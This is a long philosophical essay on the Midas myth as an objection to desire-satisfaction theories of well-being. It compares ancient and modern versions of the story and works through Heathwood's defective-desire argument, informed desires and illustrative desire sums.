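# The Midas Myth as an Objection to Desire-Satisfaction Accounts of Well-Being

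## The story of Midas and the theories of well-being it is used to test

In Greek and Roman myth, King Midas of Phrygia wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A god granted the wish, and Midas found that he could no longer eat or drink. Philosophers use the story against desire-satisfaction theories of well-being, which hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. They argue that Midas got what he wanted and it made him miserable, so getting what you want cannot be what makes a life go well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later used the same story as a warning about the goals people give to machines.

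The strength of the objection depends heavily on exactly what Midas wanted and how long he kept wanting it. Versions of the myth differ on this, and the daughter who turns to gold, the part many people remember best, is a nineteenth-century addition.

### Ovid's Midas

The fullest ancient telling is in Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, a Latin poem of the early first century. Some Phrygians catch Silenus, the old and drunken companion of the wine god Bacchus (Dionysus to the Greeks), and bring him to their king, Midas. Midas recognizes him, feasts with him for ten days and nights, and returns him to Bacchus. Bacchus is so glad to have his foster-father back that he lets Midas choose a reward. In Brookes More's 1922 translation, Midas answers, "Cause whatsoever I shall touch to change at once to yellow gold."

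The Latin is more exact about what counts as touching. In Utah State University's *Midas and the Golden Touch*, a teaching text with a literal translation, Midas asks for gold from "whatever I will have touched with my body." Because he says "body" rather than "hand," the wish also covers his lips and teeth. Bacchus grants exactly what Midas asked for, without any trick, which is why the story can be used against desire-satisfaction theories of well-being.

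Bacchus keeps his word. In the literal translation, he grants a gift that is going to do harm and grieves because Midas "had not sought better things." Midas has not touched anything yet and thinks his wish is splendid, but Bacchus already thinks it is a bad one, so he is judging it by something other than what Midas wants at that moment.

Midas goes off delighted. An oak twig, a stone, a clod of earth, some ears of wheat and an apple all turn to gold when he touches them, and the water he washes in runs off his hands as gold. He is still rejoicing when his servants lay the table. Then the bread stiffens at his touch, the meat turns to flakes of metal under his teeth, and the wine fills his mouth as liquid gold. Ovid calls him "rich and wretched" and says he "hated all he had so lately longed for." Midas lifts his arms to heaven, admits that he has done wrong, and begs Bacchus to save him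 from a curse "that looked so fair." Bacchus takes the gift back at once and sends him up the river Pactolus, past Sardis, to plunge into the spring at its source. The power passes from his body into the water, which is how the poem explains the gold in the river.

Ovid's Midas doesn't suffer for long. He turns against his wish by the first meal Ovid describes after it is granted, and the god releases him as soon as he asks. His change of heart lasts longer, and he goes to live in the woods and fields, "abhorring riches." It does not make him wise, since he soon prefers Pan's piping to Apollo's lyre, and Apollo gives him the ears of an ass. So the wish was fairly clearly bad for him during that meal, but it is much less clear how much it harmed him over his whole life.

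### What other tellers changed

Aristotle, writing more than three centuries before Ovid, mentions no rescue in the *Politics*, and readers have usually taken his Midas to starve. In discussing money, he reports that some people think wealth is just a quantity of coin. Others think coin has no natural value, because its value depends on agreement and would disappear if its users changed their minds. They point out that a man can have plenty of coin and still die of hunger, like Midas in the fable. Aristotle thinks they are right to look for another kind of wealth, which exists in nature and can sustain a household. He is correcting a mistake about what wealth is, not objecting to desire theories, and someone who thinks that well-being consists in getting what you want could agree with all of it.

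Hunger is also the point of the other ancient versions. In Lucian's *Navigium*, a comic dialogue of the second century, Adimantus furnishes an imaginary house with tables and couches of solid gold until his friend Lycinus warns him that he will end like Midas and "die of a right royal hunger." Theoi's *Midas*, an online collection of the ancient sources, includes the version by the Roman mythographer Hyginus, in which Midas is rescued. "Tortured with hunger," he begs the god to take the gift away and bathes in the Pactolus.

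None of these includes a daughter. The only children Theoi lists are two sons, Anchyrus and Lityerses. One old story comes close to the modern one, because Midas loses a child after overrating gold, though the golden touch plays no part in the loss. The earth opens at the city of Celaenae, and an oracle tells Midas to close the gap by throwing in his most precious possession. He throws in gold and silver, but the gap stays open. Anchyrus reasons that nothing is more precious than a human life, embraces his father, and rides his horse into the abyss, which closes over him.

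Nathaniel Hawthorne invented Midas's daughter for his children's book of Greek myths, *A wonder book for girls & boys*, which has a copyright date of 1851 but is often dated 1852. In the preface, he acknowledges the "great freedom of treatment" he had allowed himself. He writes in the first sentence of the Midas chapter, *The Golden Touch*, that the king had a little daughter "whom nobody but myself ever heard of," and then names her Marygold.

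Hawthorne's Midas collects gold partly for his daughter, Marygold, because he thinks the best thing he can do for her is to leave her the largest pile of coin in the world. When he wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, the stranger who grants the wish first asks whether he is sure it will satisfy him and whether he will never regret it. Midas cannot see how it could fail. The next morning, his trout turns to gold and a hot potato turns to metal in his mouth, but he still will not give up the power just to eat breakfast. He gives in only after he kisses Marygold and she turns into a statue. The stranger returns and asks whether the Golden Touch is worth more than a cup of cold water, a crust of bread, or Marygold as she was an hour ago, and each time Midas now ranks the gold lower.

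Ovid's Midas loses food and drink, which he needs but had not thought about, while Hawthorne's loses his daughter, whom he had loved all along. A theory that weighs desires by their strength may well treat the two men differently, so anyone who argues from "the Midas story" should say which version they mean.

### Praying for the wrong thing

The worry about granted wishes also arises outside the Midas myth, and is the subject of the Greek dialogue *Alcibiades 2*, also called the *Second Alcibiades*. The dialogue was passed down under Plato's name, but most scholars doubt that he wrote it, and those who reject his authorship date it to the third or second century BC. W.R.M. Lamb, who translated it in 1927, pointed out Greek expressions that he thought were later than Plato.

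Socrates meets the ambitious young Alcibiades, who is on his way to pray, and warns him that a person might pray for great evils, believing them to be good, just when the gods are inclined to grant prayers. He gives the example of Oedipus, who prayed that his sons would divide their inheritance with the sword, which they did. Alcibiades objects that Oedipus was mad and that nobody of sound mind would pray like that. Socrates eventually sets the example aside because Oedipus was angry and did not think he was asking for something good, whereas Socrates is worried about people who do.

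Socrates asks Alcibiades to suppose that the god offered him Athens to rule, then all of Greece, then Europe as well. Alcibiades would go away overjoyed, and he agrees that anybody would. But he would not accept the offer if it meant losing his life, or if he were going to use the power in an evil and harmful way. Alcibiades really does want power, but he stops wanting it when Socrates adds a fact about what it would lead to.

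Socrates then gives examples from recent history. A favorite of King Archelaus of Macedonia murdered him for the throne, expecting to be happy, but after three or four days others plotted against him and he died too. Athenians who had wanted to be generals got their commands and ended up exiled or dead. People who had prayed for children had wicked ones, or lost good ones, and wished they had never had any. Socrates says that after a little while such people "change their tune, and retract all their former prayers," as Midas does in Ovid.

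Socrates recommends a prayer, which he credits to an old poet, asking Zeus to give us what is good whether we pray for it or not. It continues, "But what is grievous, even if we pray for it, do thou avert." Anyone who says this prayer admits that what they ask for can differ from what is good for them, but they have not yet said what makes a thing good for them. One answer is that some things, such as health, are simply good for people. A desire theorist could answer instead that a thing is good for us if we would ask for it if we could see as far as Zeus does.

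Socrates himself, however, does not think that more knowledge always helps. If a man sets out to kill Pericles but cannot recognize him, his ignorance is a good thing. Socrates argues that knowledge without knowledge of what is best will harm its owner more often than it helps. If that is right, telling Midas more facts about gold and digestion might not be enough to fix his wishes. Alcibiades decides to put off his sacrifice until he has learned what to ask for.

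### Well-being, desires and informed desires

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, which is separate from how moral or admirable the life is. A nurse who ruins her health working through an epidemic may lead an admirable life that goes badly for her. Ovid remarks that the gold tormented Midas no more than he deserved. Even if he did deserve it, the torment was bad for him. The philosopher Chris Heathwood notes in *Subjective theories of well-being* that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to how an act affects people's welfare, and so does any sensible way of choosing between laws or political systems.

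Philosophers usually work with three accounts of well-being, which Plant (2025) calls canonical in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*. Hedonists think that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Objective-list theorists think that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not the person cares about them. Desire-satisfaction theorists think that well-being consists in getting what you want, so how well a life goes is "entirely determined by the fulfilment and frustration" of the person's desires (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023, *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*). A hedonist can easily explain why a starving Midas is badly off, since he is in pain, and an objective-list theorist can put health on the list. The case is harder for a desire theorist to explain, because Midas got what he wished for.

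In these theories, a desire counts as satisfied if what you want comes about, even if you never hear of it and feel nothing. If you want your sister's plane to land safely, the landing satisfies your desire even if you are asleep. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), says that nearly all desire theorists take stronger desires to count for more, and frustration to be bad for a person just as satisfaction is good. They disagree about how to evaluate a whole life. Some add up all its satisfactions and frustrations. Others ask which life, taken as a whole, the person most wants to lead. The two methods can give different answers, because a person may prefer a life with fewer satisfied desires.

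Not every desire is a good candidate for counting. Heathwood describes a woman who wants it to snow in the mountains, but only because she is going there to ski. It snows, and she has to cancel the trip. She got what she wanted and it did her no good. Her desire for snow was instrumental, a desire for something as a means to something else. A basic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and the usual fix is to count only those. (Even this is a little uncomfortable, as Heathwood points out. A father who longs to see top grades on his son's report card seems to benefit when they arrive, although he may want them only for what they lead to.)

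Most people want gold for what it buys. If that is true of Midas, then his desire for gold was like the desire for snow, and satisfying it was never supposed to benefit him. Ovid doesn't say whether it is. Hawthorne's Midas wants a fortune to leave to his daughter, but he also locks himself in a cellar to sift gold dust through his fingers, which he seems to enjoy for its own sake.

Counting only basic desires does not resolve a harder kind of case. In Heathwood's example, he badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. His desire is basic, because he wants to eat the pie for its own sake, but it is also ill-informed, meaning that he has it only because he lacks, or does not grasp, some relevant fact. An actual-desire theory counts this desire because it counts all the desires a person has, whatever they know. An informed-desire theory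 counts the desires the person would have if they knew and grasped the relevant facts, an amendment that goes back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. If Midas wanted gold for its own sake, his wish seems much like Heathwood's desire for the pie.

### Why people hold desire theories anyway

Desire theories have a large following despite such cases. Some writers think they have been the dominant view among economists and philosophers for the last century or so. Their popularity is fairly new. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates' opponent Callicles says that a man should let his desires grow as large as they can and then satisfy them all, and for a long time philosophers mostly brought up the idea to reject it.

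One argument for a link between welfare and desire starts from a principle of Peter Railton's. *Facts and Values* (1986) holds that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what the person would to some extent find "compelling or attractive, at least if he were rational and aware." If a friend takes you to the opera every week because opera is good for people, but it bores you and always will, it is hard to believe that your friend is doing you any good. Wanting something is a plain way of finding it attractive, so Railton's principle suggests that well-being has something to do with desire. But the principle allows for a requirement that the person be rational and aware. Midas was largely unaware of what he was wishing for, so the principle does not require that a wish like his should count.

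Objective theories have a problem here because they can imply that a life is good for someone who cares about nothing in it. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* describes this as a worry about alienation. Desire theories avoid it but have to deal with defective desires, such as the one for the pie. Some philosophers want a hybrid theory, on which a thing benefits you only if it is worth having and you have a favorable attitude toward it.

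Economists had a more practical reason. A.C. Pigou, writing in 1920, still thought welfare consisted of states of consciousness. But he wanted something economists could measure, so he proposed using money, which tracks states of mind only indirectly, through what people desire and avoid. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and kept the preferences, treating getting what you prefer as welfare itself rather than a sign of it. In 1977 John Harsanyi made this a principle, which he called "preference autonomy": in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." The principle appeals to people who dislike being told what is good for them. But Midas is an awkward case for Harsanyi, because Midas wanted the gold and Bacchus could see that it would be bad for him.

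Desire theorists can also account for much of what their rivals say. Nearly everyone wants friends and knowledge, which would explain why these look like goods for everybody. Desire theorists also have an easier time than hedonists with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives you whatever pleasant experiences you like while you lie in a tank. Many people do not want to spend their lives in it, and desire theorists, unlike hedonists, can say that this is why it would not be the best life for them.

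Many social scientists think of well-being as satisfaction with one's life, and Plant argues that this view is a whole-life desire theory. If Plant is right, an objection to desire theories may also apply to the view these social scientists hold.

Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem ill-informed desires are for the actual-desire theory. Heathwood, in a 2005 article on defective desires, lists several writers who think they refute it. James Griffin called the objection "overwhelming," and Robert Adams thought it "the gravest disadvantage of the theory." Most desire theorists have conceded the point and moved to informed desires, and Murphy (1999) describes a consensus among them that the theory is indefensible without some such move. Murphy thinks the consensus should be reconsidered. Heathwood goes further and defends the theory with people's actual desires left as they are.

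## How to state the objection so that it can be tested

The objection is usually stated as "Midas got his wish and was miserable," which sounds convincing but is hard to test. Midas wanted many things, including his dinner, and he got only one of them. "Miserable" also describes how he felt at the table, while desire-satisfaction accounts are about how well his life goes.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, gives the argument a form that is easier to test, although he goes on to reject it. He calls a desire defective if satisfying it does not make the person better off. In slightly simpler words than his, the argument is:

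1. Some desires are defective.
2. If the actual-desire theory is true, no desires are defective.
3. So the actual-desire theory is false.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. Premise 1 requires only one defective desire, so one well-described Midas would make it true. Premise 2 is supposed to follow from the theory. In the simple version that Heathwood defends, satisfying a basic desire is always good in itself for the person, whatever the desire is for, and frustrating one is always bad. Instrumental desires don't count in this theory, so the critic has to find a defective desire among the basic ones.

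Heathwood also warns that "better off" has to mean the same thing in both premises. (His reply to the objection is that no single meaning makes both of them true.)

### Who accepts the argument

Besides Griffin and Adams, Heathwood quotes Fred Feldman, who called defective desires "the central problem" for the actual-desire theory. Heathwood also names Elizabeth Anderson, Richard Brandt, Thomas Carson, Shelly Kagan, Richard Kraut and Thomas Schwartz as endorsing the objection.

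The philosophers on this list do not all have the same kind of desire in mind. Carson discusses a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river and does not know that it is polluted. Kraut's example is a man who feels so guilty about his past crimes that he wants to be badly off, and punishes himself by taking a boring and arduous job. Heathwood credits Schwartz with the case of a patient who knows he needs the dentist's drill and still does not want it. Of these three men, only the man at the river is ignorant of anything important. So the list is weaker evidence about Midas than it looks, because someone can think that some defective desires refute the theory without thinking that ignorant ones do.

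Some people on the list also favor desire theories. Heathwood elsewhere names Brandt as an early advocate of a preference-based account of welfare. This is consistent because the argument's conclusion is only about actual desires.

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, draw a broader conclusion from a similar argument about cost-benefit analysis, in which economists measure welfare by preference satisfaction and infer people's preferences from what they would pay. They argue that people with false beliefs may prefer what is worse for them, even when thinking only of themselves, "so welfare is not preference satisfaction." But false beliefs are a problem mainly for theories that count people's actual preferences. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* separates theories about actual, informed and ideal preferences, and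 defends only the informed kind.

### Rivers, pies and Midas

Philosophers often make this argument with more ordinary examples than Midas. In the river case, the man would not want to drink if he knew about the pollution, and he would be better off not drinking. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) introduces the problem of ill-informed desires with a similar case, in which someone wants cherry pie but does not know they are allergic to it. In a version on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2004), Richard wants Mexican food and goes to a neighborhood restaurant. He does not know that the salsa is full of salmonella, and he dies two days later.

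In each case, someone wants a thing, misses an important fact about it, gets it and suffers. Midas fits this pattern, except that he could have worked out the problem from the words of his wish, since he was obviously going to touch bread. The man at the river could not have discovered the pollution by thinking harder about his thirst. Midas probably knew every fact he needed but failed to put them together. His desire still counts as ill-informed because he did not grasp what he was asking for.

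In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) mentions Midas while discussing whether AI systems should follow instructions literally. Gabriel takes the example from Stuart Russell and writes that Midas gets precisely what he asks for, "not what he really wanted." This natural reading of the story doesn't help a critic of desire theories, because a desire theorist can agree that things went badly for Midas if he did not get what he really wanted. The critic needs a version of the story in which Midas really wanted what he got.

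The critic has to show that Midas wanted something for its own sake, that he got it while he still wanted it, and that getting it left him no better off than he would otherwise have been. Ovid leaves some of this open, so it helps to distinguish three men who could all have made the same wish to Bacchus.

### The buyer

Midas asked for a power, but he might have wanted the power itself, the gold it would produce, or the things the gold would buy.

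Suppose Midas wanted gold only for what it would buy, such as good dinners, wine and a soft bed. Call this man the buyer. With the golden touch, he can pay for any dinner in Phrygia, but the dinner turns to metal when he tries to eat it. So he has the gold but not the things he wanted it for.

The buyer is mistaken about a fact, because he thinks the golden touch will lead to good dinners. But his case does not support the critic's objection. His desire for gold is instrumental, like the skier's desire for snow, so satisfying it does not count towards his well-being. His basic desires are for the dinners, the wine and the bed, and the golden touch frustrates them. A desire theorist can therefore easily explain why he is badly off.

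Another example on Leiter Reports has the same weakness. John wants to be a professional philosopher, so he goes to graduate school and pursues the career, but finds out too late that he is not smart or creative enough. He has wasted years and would have done much better in economics. The example is meant to show that satisfying his preferences made him worse off. But the preference John satisfied was to go to graduate school, which he presumably wanted mainly as a way to become a philosopher, and he did not become one.

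The river case needs care for the same reason. Few people want to drink from one particular river for its own sake, and the thirsty man would presumably be just as happy with a clean well. Heathwood therefore supposes that the man's basic desire is to quench his thirst within the next hour. The polluted water does that, so he gets something he wanted for its own sake, and the case still works.

### Ovid's Midas

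In Ovid, Midas is thrilled by a golden twig and a golden clod of earth before he has tried to buy anything with them, so it is reasonable to read him as wanting golden things for their own sake. "Ovid's Midas" will mean Midas read this way. He has a basic desire, gets what he wants, and comes to hate it at dinner. He is also mistaken about what the wish will do to his food, and he stops wanting the golden touch as soon as he finds out.

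Because Midas changes his mind, it matters when his desire counts as satisfied. Heathwood's theory includes a concurrence requirement, under which a satisfied desire benefits someone only while they still have the desire. If someone wants fame today but gets it tomorrow, when they no longer want it, their desire for fame was not satisfied, no matter how long they had wanted it.

By this rule, Midas's desire in Ovid is satisfied from the moment he changes the oak twig to gold until he turns against the gold at dinner. But he is delighted for nearly all of that time. Once he is wretched, he no longer wants the gold around him, so the critic can't point to a satisfied desire for it. The critic could say that the earlier satisfaction was defective because of what it led to, or could reject the concurrence requirement and say that the old wish still counts during dinner. The second reply would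 be awkward, because at dinner Midas also wants to be rid of the golden touch, and a desire theorist would count this new desire too.

Heathwood quotes Sidgwick's complaint that what we most want often turns out to be "Dead Sea apples," which are "mere dust and ashes in the eating." Mariqueo-Russell treats these disappointments as a separate objection to desire theories, based on the intuition that a fulfilled desire does not improve our well-being if it leaves us disappointed and without any feeling of satisfaction. But such a disappointment need not be harmful. Someone who longs for a sports car and is bored with it within a week may be no worse off than before, apart from the money. Midas's gold both disappointed him and stopped him from eating. If the critic objects only to the disappointment, Midas's hunger is irrelevant.

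### The miser

The miser also wants gold for its own sake, but he goes on wanting it while he starves. He knew that he would not be able to eat, and he made the wish anyway. When his fish turns to gold on the plate, he is hungry and pleased. (Hawthorne's Midas is a little like this, but only until he loses his daughter.)

The miser is not mistaken about any fact. If he is mistaken at all, it is about how much gold is worth. The standard informed-desire theory, as Heathwood describes it, would not correct that mistake, because it corrects people only about "non-evaluative facts," which exclude judgments about what is good or worthwhile. Even if the miser had not foreseen the golden fish, his desire would not be ill-informed, because he keeps the desire after he finds out.

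So a critic who uses the miser is making a different objection from one who uses the river or the pie. The miser also differs from the dentist's patient, who is weak-willed and would go to the dentist if he had more self-control. The miser may have plenty of self-control and be using it to keep himself from eating.

A closer match is John Rawls's example of a man whose only desire is to count blades of grass. Heathwood calls this desire pointless, and reports the thought that the man would be better off if he wanted and did something more worthwhile. He doesn't think the example succeeds. In his view, the grass counter's life lacks excellence, which is different from well-being, and we would probably harm the man by stopping him from counting. It is harder to say this about the miser, who is starving. Since he is hungry, he presumably has some desire to eat, but his desire for gold is stronger.

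### Better off than what?

Premise 1 also depends on which lives the critic compares. Heathwood distinguishes two comparisons. We find out whether something is bad in itself for a person by comparing two lives that are exactly alike except that only one contains it. We find out whether it is bad overall by comparing the life the person would lead if it happened, including its consequences, to the life they would lead if it did not.

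Whether the golden touch made Midas's life worse overall depends on which alternative life we compare it with. Bacchus had offered him any reward he liked. Without the golden touch, Midas might have gone home with nothing and eaten an ordinary dinner, or he might have asked for something much better. The fairer comparison is probably with the life in which he goes home without a reward. Comparing his life with the one he would have had after the best possible wish does not show that the golden touch harmed him, because even a perfectly pleasant gift could be worse than the best gift available.

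How much Midas loses also depends on the version of the story. In Aristotle's version he loses the rest of his life if he starves, but in Ovid's he misses little more than one meal.

It is even harder to say whether the golden touch was bad in itself. Golden bread was part of what Midas asked for, because he wanted everything he touched to turn to gold. But his hunger followed only because human beings need food, and a Midas who never needed to eat could have lived comfortably with golden bread. So a critic who thinks the golden touch was bad in itself has to leave the hunger out, and it is then unclear what was so bad about the touch.

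If the critic means that the golden touch was bad overall, the hunger counts as part of the harm, and Ovid's Midas would agree that he was worse off at dinner. The miser would disagree, so the critic has to argue that he is badly off even though he doesn't think so. Saying that food is good for him whether or not he wants it would not be enough, because that assumes desire theories are false, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

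## Adding up Midas's actual desires over his life

The Midas myth refutes the actual-desire theory only if Midas is badly off and the theory implies that he is well off. To find out what the theory implies, we have to add up all his desires, including his desire to eat dinner.

In Heathwood's simple version of the theory, the size of each benefit or harm equals the strength of the desire, and the value of a life, or of any part of it, is the sum of these benefits and harms:

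well-being = total strength of satisfied basic desires − total strength of frustrated basic desires

A person also gains more the longer they have something while still wanting it, but how long they wanted it before they got it makes no difference.

### Three days with the golden touch

Ovid doesn't give any numbers, so suppose that each day Midas wants gold with a strength of 10, food with a strength of 8 and drink with a strength of 10. In the poem, Bacchus takes the gift back as soon as Midas asks, but suppose that he takes three days to answer, so that the wish has more time to harm Midas.

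| | With the golden touch | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10 − 8 − 10 = −8 | −10 + 8 + 10 = +8 |
| Day 2 | −10 − 8 − 10 = −28 | −10 + 8 + 10 = +8 |
| Day 3 | −10 − 8 − 10 = −28 | −10 + 8 + 10 = +8 |
| Total | −64 | +24 |

On the first day, Midas has his gold but cannot eat or drink. By the second day he hates the gold and wants to be rid of it, again with a strength of 10, so still having it counts against him. Without the wish, he goes on wanting gold he doesn't have, but he gets his meals.

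On the actual-desire theory, the wish therefore leaves Midas 88 points worse off, so it was bad for him, as the critic says. An economist who looked only at what Midas preferred when he spoke to Bacchus would conclude that it was good for him.

Midas's change of heart lowers his total, but the golden touch would be bad for him even without it. If he had loved the gold for all three days, he would have scored −8 each day and −24 in total, which is still well below +24. This is because his desire for gold is weaker than his desires for food and drink, which have a combined strength of 18. The numbers are invented, but Ovid's Midas also seems to want gold less than food and drink, since he begs to lose the gold at the first meal it spoils.

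Suppose, following Ovid's ending, that Bacchus rescues Midas on the first evening and Midas never wants gold again. He scores −8 on the first day and +18 on each of the next two, because he gets his food and drink and no longer has a frustrated desire for gold. His total is +28, slightly more than the +24 he would have had without the wish, and the gap grows by 10 with every further day he lives. This result is strange but not absurd, since one bad day may be worth enduring to lose a craving he could never have satisfied. On the actual-desire theory, then, the wish makes Midas worse off only if it lasts long enough or leaves him still wanting gold.

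### The morning before the meal

The sum also comes out differently if we stop it just before the servants lay the table, when Midas has spent a quarter of a day turning things to gold and isn't hungry yet. He has +2.5 for gold by then, whereas without the wish he would have −2.5. The theory therefore implies that the wish has been good for him up to that point.

Heathwood thinks this kind of verdict is correct, and he uses it to answer the argument from defective desires. In his example of the polluted river, he first compares two whole lives. If the thirsty man drinks, his life goes well for a few minutes and then badly, because he falls ill. If he doesn't, he stays thirsty for a while, but nothing worse happens. The second life has a better balance of satisfaction over frustration, so the theory implies that drinking is bad for him overall. If "defective" means bad overall, the theory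 allows for defective desires, and the critic's second premise is false.

Heathwood then imagines both lives ending a few minutes after the man decides, before any illness. In one he has a parched throat, and in the other he has had his drink. The second now seems better, so quenching his thirst wasn't bad in itself. If "defective" means bad in itself, the critic's first premise is false, at least for ill-informed desires.

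Supporters of the theory can give an example with a larger benefit than a few minutes without thirst. Mariqueo-Russell (2019), in *The problems of defective desires, dead sea apples, and intrinsically quirky desires*, imagines a drug that lets people function perfectly without sleep but kills them exactly a year after the first dose. Someone who takes it without knowing that it kills spends the year making things and seeing friends during hours they would have slept through. If the world ended just before the drug killed them, taking it would have been good for them.

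Midas's morning resembles that year on a smaller scale. He is delighted with his golden twig and apple, and if he had died before dinner of an unrelated cause, it would be hard to say how the wish had harmed him. Bacchus was already grieving, but only because he could foresee what would happen at dinner.

Midas's delight makes his good morning less useful as evidence for a desire theory, because a hedonist would also say the morning was good for him, since he enjoyed it. Heathwood's comparison has the same weakness. The man who drinks satisfies a desire, but he also gets some enjoyment and loses an annoying thirst. A better test would be a Midas who still wants the golden twig when he gets it but feels nothing. The desire theory implies that he gains just as much from the twig as the delighted Midas does, which is much less obvious.

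Some bad wishes bring no period of benefit before the harm. In another of Mariqueo-Russell's examples, a man wants to drink the coffee in front of him and stirs in salt, thinking it is sugar. The first sip disgusts him. We cannot imagine his life ending after the benefit but before the harm, because the harm comes with that first sip. If Midas had made his wish with the wine already at his lips, he would have been in much the same position.

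### Dead Sea apples

Sidgwick's "Dead Sea apples," which people long for and then find worthless, look like satisfied desires that do no good at all.

Heathwood answers with the concurrence requirement. Suppose someone watches late-night advertisements and longs for a vacuum device that cuts hair. If they no longer want it when it arrives, getting it does not benefit them, on his theory. If they are still pleased with it, Heathwood says it has made them better off, however silly the advertisement was.

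Lauinger (2011), in *Dead Sea Apples and Desire-Fulfillment Welfare Theories*, thinks these cases give us reason to reject desire theories, including those that count idealized desires. He also argues that the concurrence requirement doesn't deal with all of them, because some people keep wanting a thing while they have it but don't benefit from it.

Midas enjoys his gold until dinner, so it becomes a Dead Sea apple only then. Suppose we drop the concurrence requirement and let his original wish keep counting after he has turned against the gold. On days two and three, he gets +10 for the old wish and −10 for the new wish to be rid of the golden touch. These cancel out, leaving −18 a day from his other desires. His total with the golden touch rises from −64 to −44, still far below the +24 he would have without it.

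Another way of dropping the requirement does change the verdict. Some philosophers, such as Dale Dorsey, think that a satisfied desire benefits a person at the time they have the desire, even if they get the thing later. Suppose that Midas had spent the previous five days wanting to have gold one day. Each of those days counts −10 for gold without the golden touch and +10 with it, so the wish gains 100 points from the past. That is more than the 88 points it loses over the three days, so the theory now implies that the wish was good for him.

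Paul Forrester, in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, gives a reason to resist this. He thinks how much a thing benefits you at a given time should match how strongly you want it at that time, so if you don't want it at all, it doesn't benefit you. Eating when you are full does nothing for you, even if you were hungry this morning. "Well-being is about getting what you want when you want it," he writes. A desire theorist who disagrees has to say what, other than the person's attitudes at the time, determines the size of the benefit.

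The concurrence requirement has problems too. Mariqueo-Russell notes that some people want things for the future whether or not they will still want them then. A committed vegetarian may want never to eat meat again, even if she later stops caring about animals. Under the concurrence requirement, avoiding meat after she changes her mind would not benefit her by fulfilling her earlier desire. The requirement also makes distance in time matter in a way that distance in space does not. If you want there to be life on Mars and there is some now, you benefit even if you never hear about it, but if you want there to be life on Mars one day and it appears in three hundred years, you don't benefit.

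Strong desires that pass quickly raise a further difficulty. Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, objects that if only strength at the time matters, a driver in a rage may gain more from shouting at another motorist than from finishing a book he has moderately wanted to write for years. He suggests counting a desire's average strength over its lifetime and giving extra weight to desires that last. This would probably make Midas's wish look even worse, since Ovid says he had longed for the gold only recently, whereas he has presumably wanted food and drink all his life.

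### Counting the hours

The table counts each desire as either satisfied or frustrated for a whole day. This simplification matters more than it might seem.

Heathwood deals with desires that change in strength by dividing time into instants and measuring the desire's strength at each one. Mariqueo-Russell objects that this gives too much weight to activities that take a long time. If an instant lasts a second, someone who wants to play football satisfies 5,400 desires by playing for ninety minutes, while someone who wants to reach the summit of Everest satisfies one, when they get there.

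The same thing happens to Midas if we count by the hour. Suppose he wants gold for all sixteen hours he is awake. When he has his meals, he wants food for only about four hours and drink for another four. If his desires are as strong as before, his ordinary day without the golden touch comes to −160 + 32 + 40 = −88. With the golden touch, he is hungry and thirsty for all sixteen hours, so even while he still loves the gold, his day comes to 160 − 128 − 160 = −128. The wish is still worse for him. But his ordinary day now seems dreadful too, even though he is healthy and has eaten well, only because he wants gold for more hours than he wants food or drink.

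One way to avoid this is to deny that going without gold harms Midas. Daniel Pallies, whose work Mariqueo-Russell describes, separates attractions from aversions. On his view, failing to get something you are attracted to doesn't make you worse off, and avoiding something you are averse to doesn't make you better off. Suppose that Midas is attracted to gold and averse to hunger and thirst. Without the golden touch he scores zero each day, so an ordinary day without gold is no longer a misfortune. With it he still scores −64 over the three days, so the wish is still bad for him.

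### Does Midas have to know?

So far, the theory has counted satisfied desires whether or not the person knows they are satisfied. Heathwood thinks this is a more serious problem than defective desires. He says the simple actual-desire theory is probably false, and the case that troubles him most is Derek Parfit's stranger on a train. You meet a stranger who has what people think is a fatal illness, and you strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and he later recovers without your hearing of it. It is hard to believe that his recovery makes your life go better.

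Forrester therefore adds that you benefit from a satisfied desire only while you are aware both that you want the thing and that it has happened. In one of his examples, a writer in a repressive country has a friend smuggle out his manuscript. It is published abroad to great acclaim, but he never finds out. The writer's desire is about his own life, unlike the desire about the stranger, but Forrester still thinks the writer doesn't benefit.

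You also have to be aware of the thing in the way you wanted it. Lois Lane wants to kiss Superman and wants just as strongly not to kiss Clark Kent. Kissing Superman is good for her until she finds out that he is Clark Kent. Midas likewise sees his apple in the morning as a piece of gold, which he wants, and not as food he can no longer eat. If Forrester is right, the apple can be good for Midas in the morning and bad for him at dinner, although it has been solid gold all along.

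### The buyer's false belief

The buyer, who wants gold only for what it can buy, has false beliefs about the golden touch. Murphy (1999) argues in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that a desire theorist can deal with such beliefs without switching to informed desires.

One of his arguments is reported in *Instrumental desire* (Pruss, 2010). We explain people's actions by their desires. If a woman wants to be healthy and believes that jogging will make her healthy, that is enough to explain why she jogs, without supposing that she also has a separate desire to jog. In the same way, the buyer wants good dinners and believes that gold will get them for him, which is enough to explain what he asks of Bacchus. He never had a separate desire for gold, so the theory has no ill-informed desire to count.

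With the golden touch, Midas scores −8 − 10 = −18 a day. Without it, he gets his dinner and his wine and scores +18. If we had wrongly given him 10 points for the gold, he would have scored −8, and the total would have left out more than half of the harm.

In a comment on Pruss's post, Heath White questions the claim that people have no separate desires for means. White points out that the same reasoning would apply to beliefs. If you believe one thing because it follows from two others, you still believe it, and White doesn't know of anyone who denies this. The buyer's sum is the same whoever is right, because Heathwood leaves out instrumental desires.

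A false belief can also lead someone to want a thing for its own sake. Perhaps Midas first wanted gold because he thought it would make people love him, and then came to want it for itself. Murphy sees no reason to discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. The blog post *desires based on false beliefs* (2010) defends a similar position by separating three ways a false belief can matter, each of which gives a different sum for Midas's first day.

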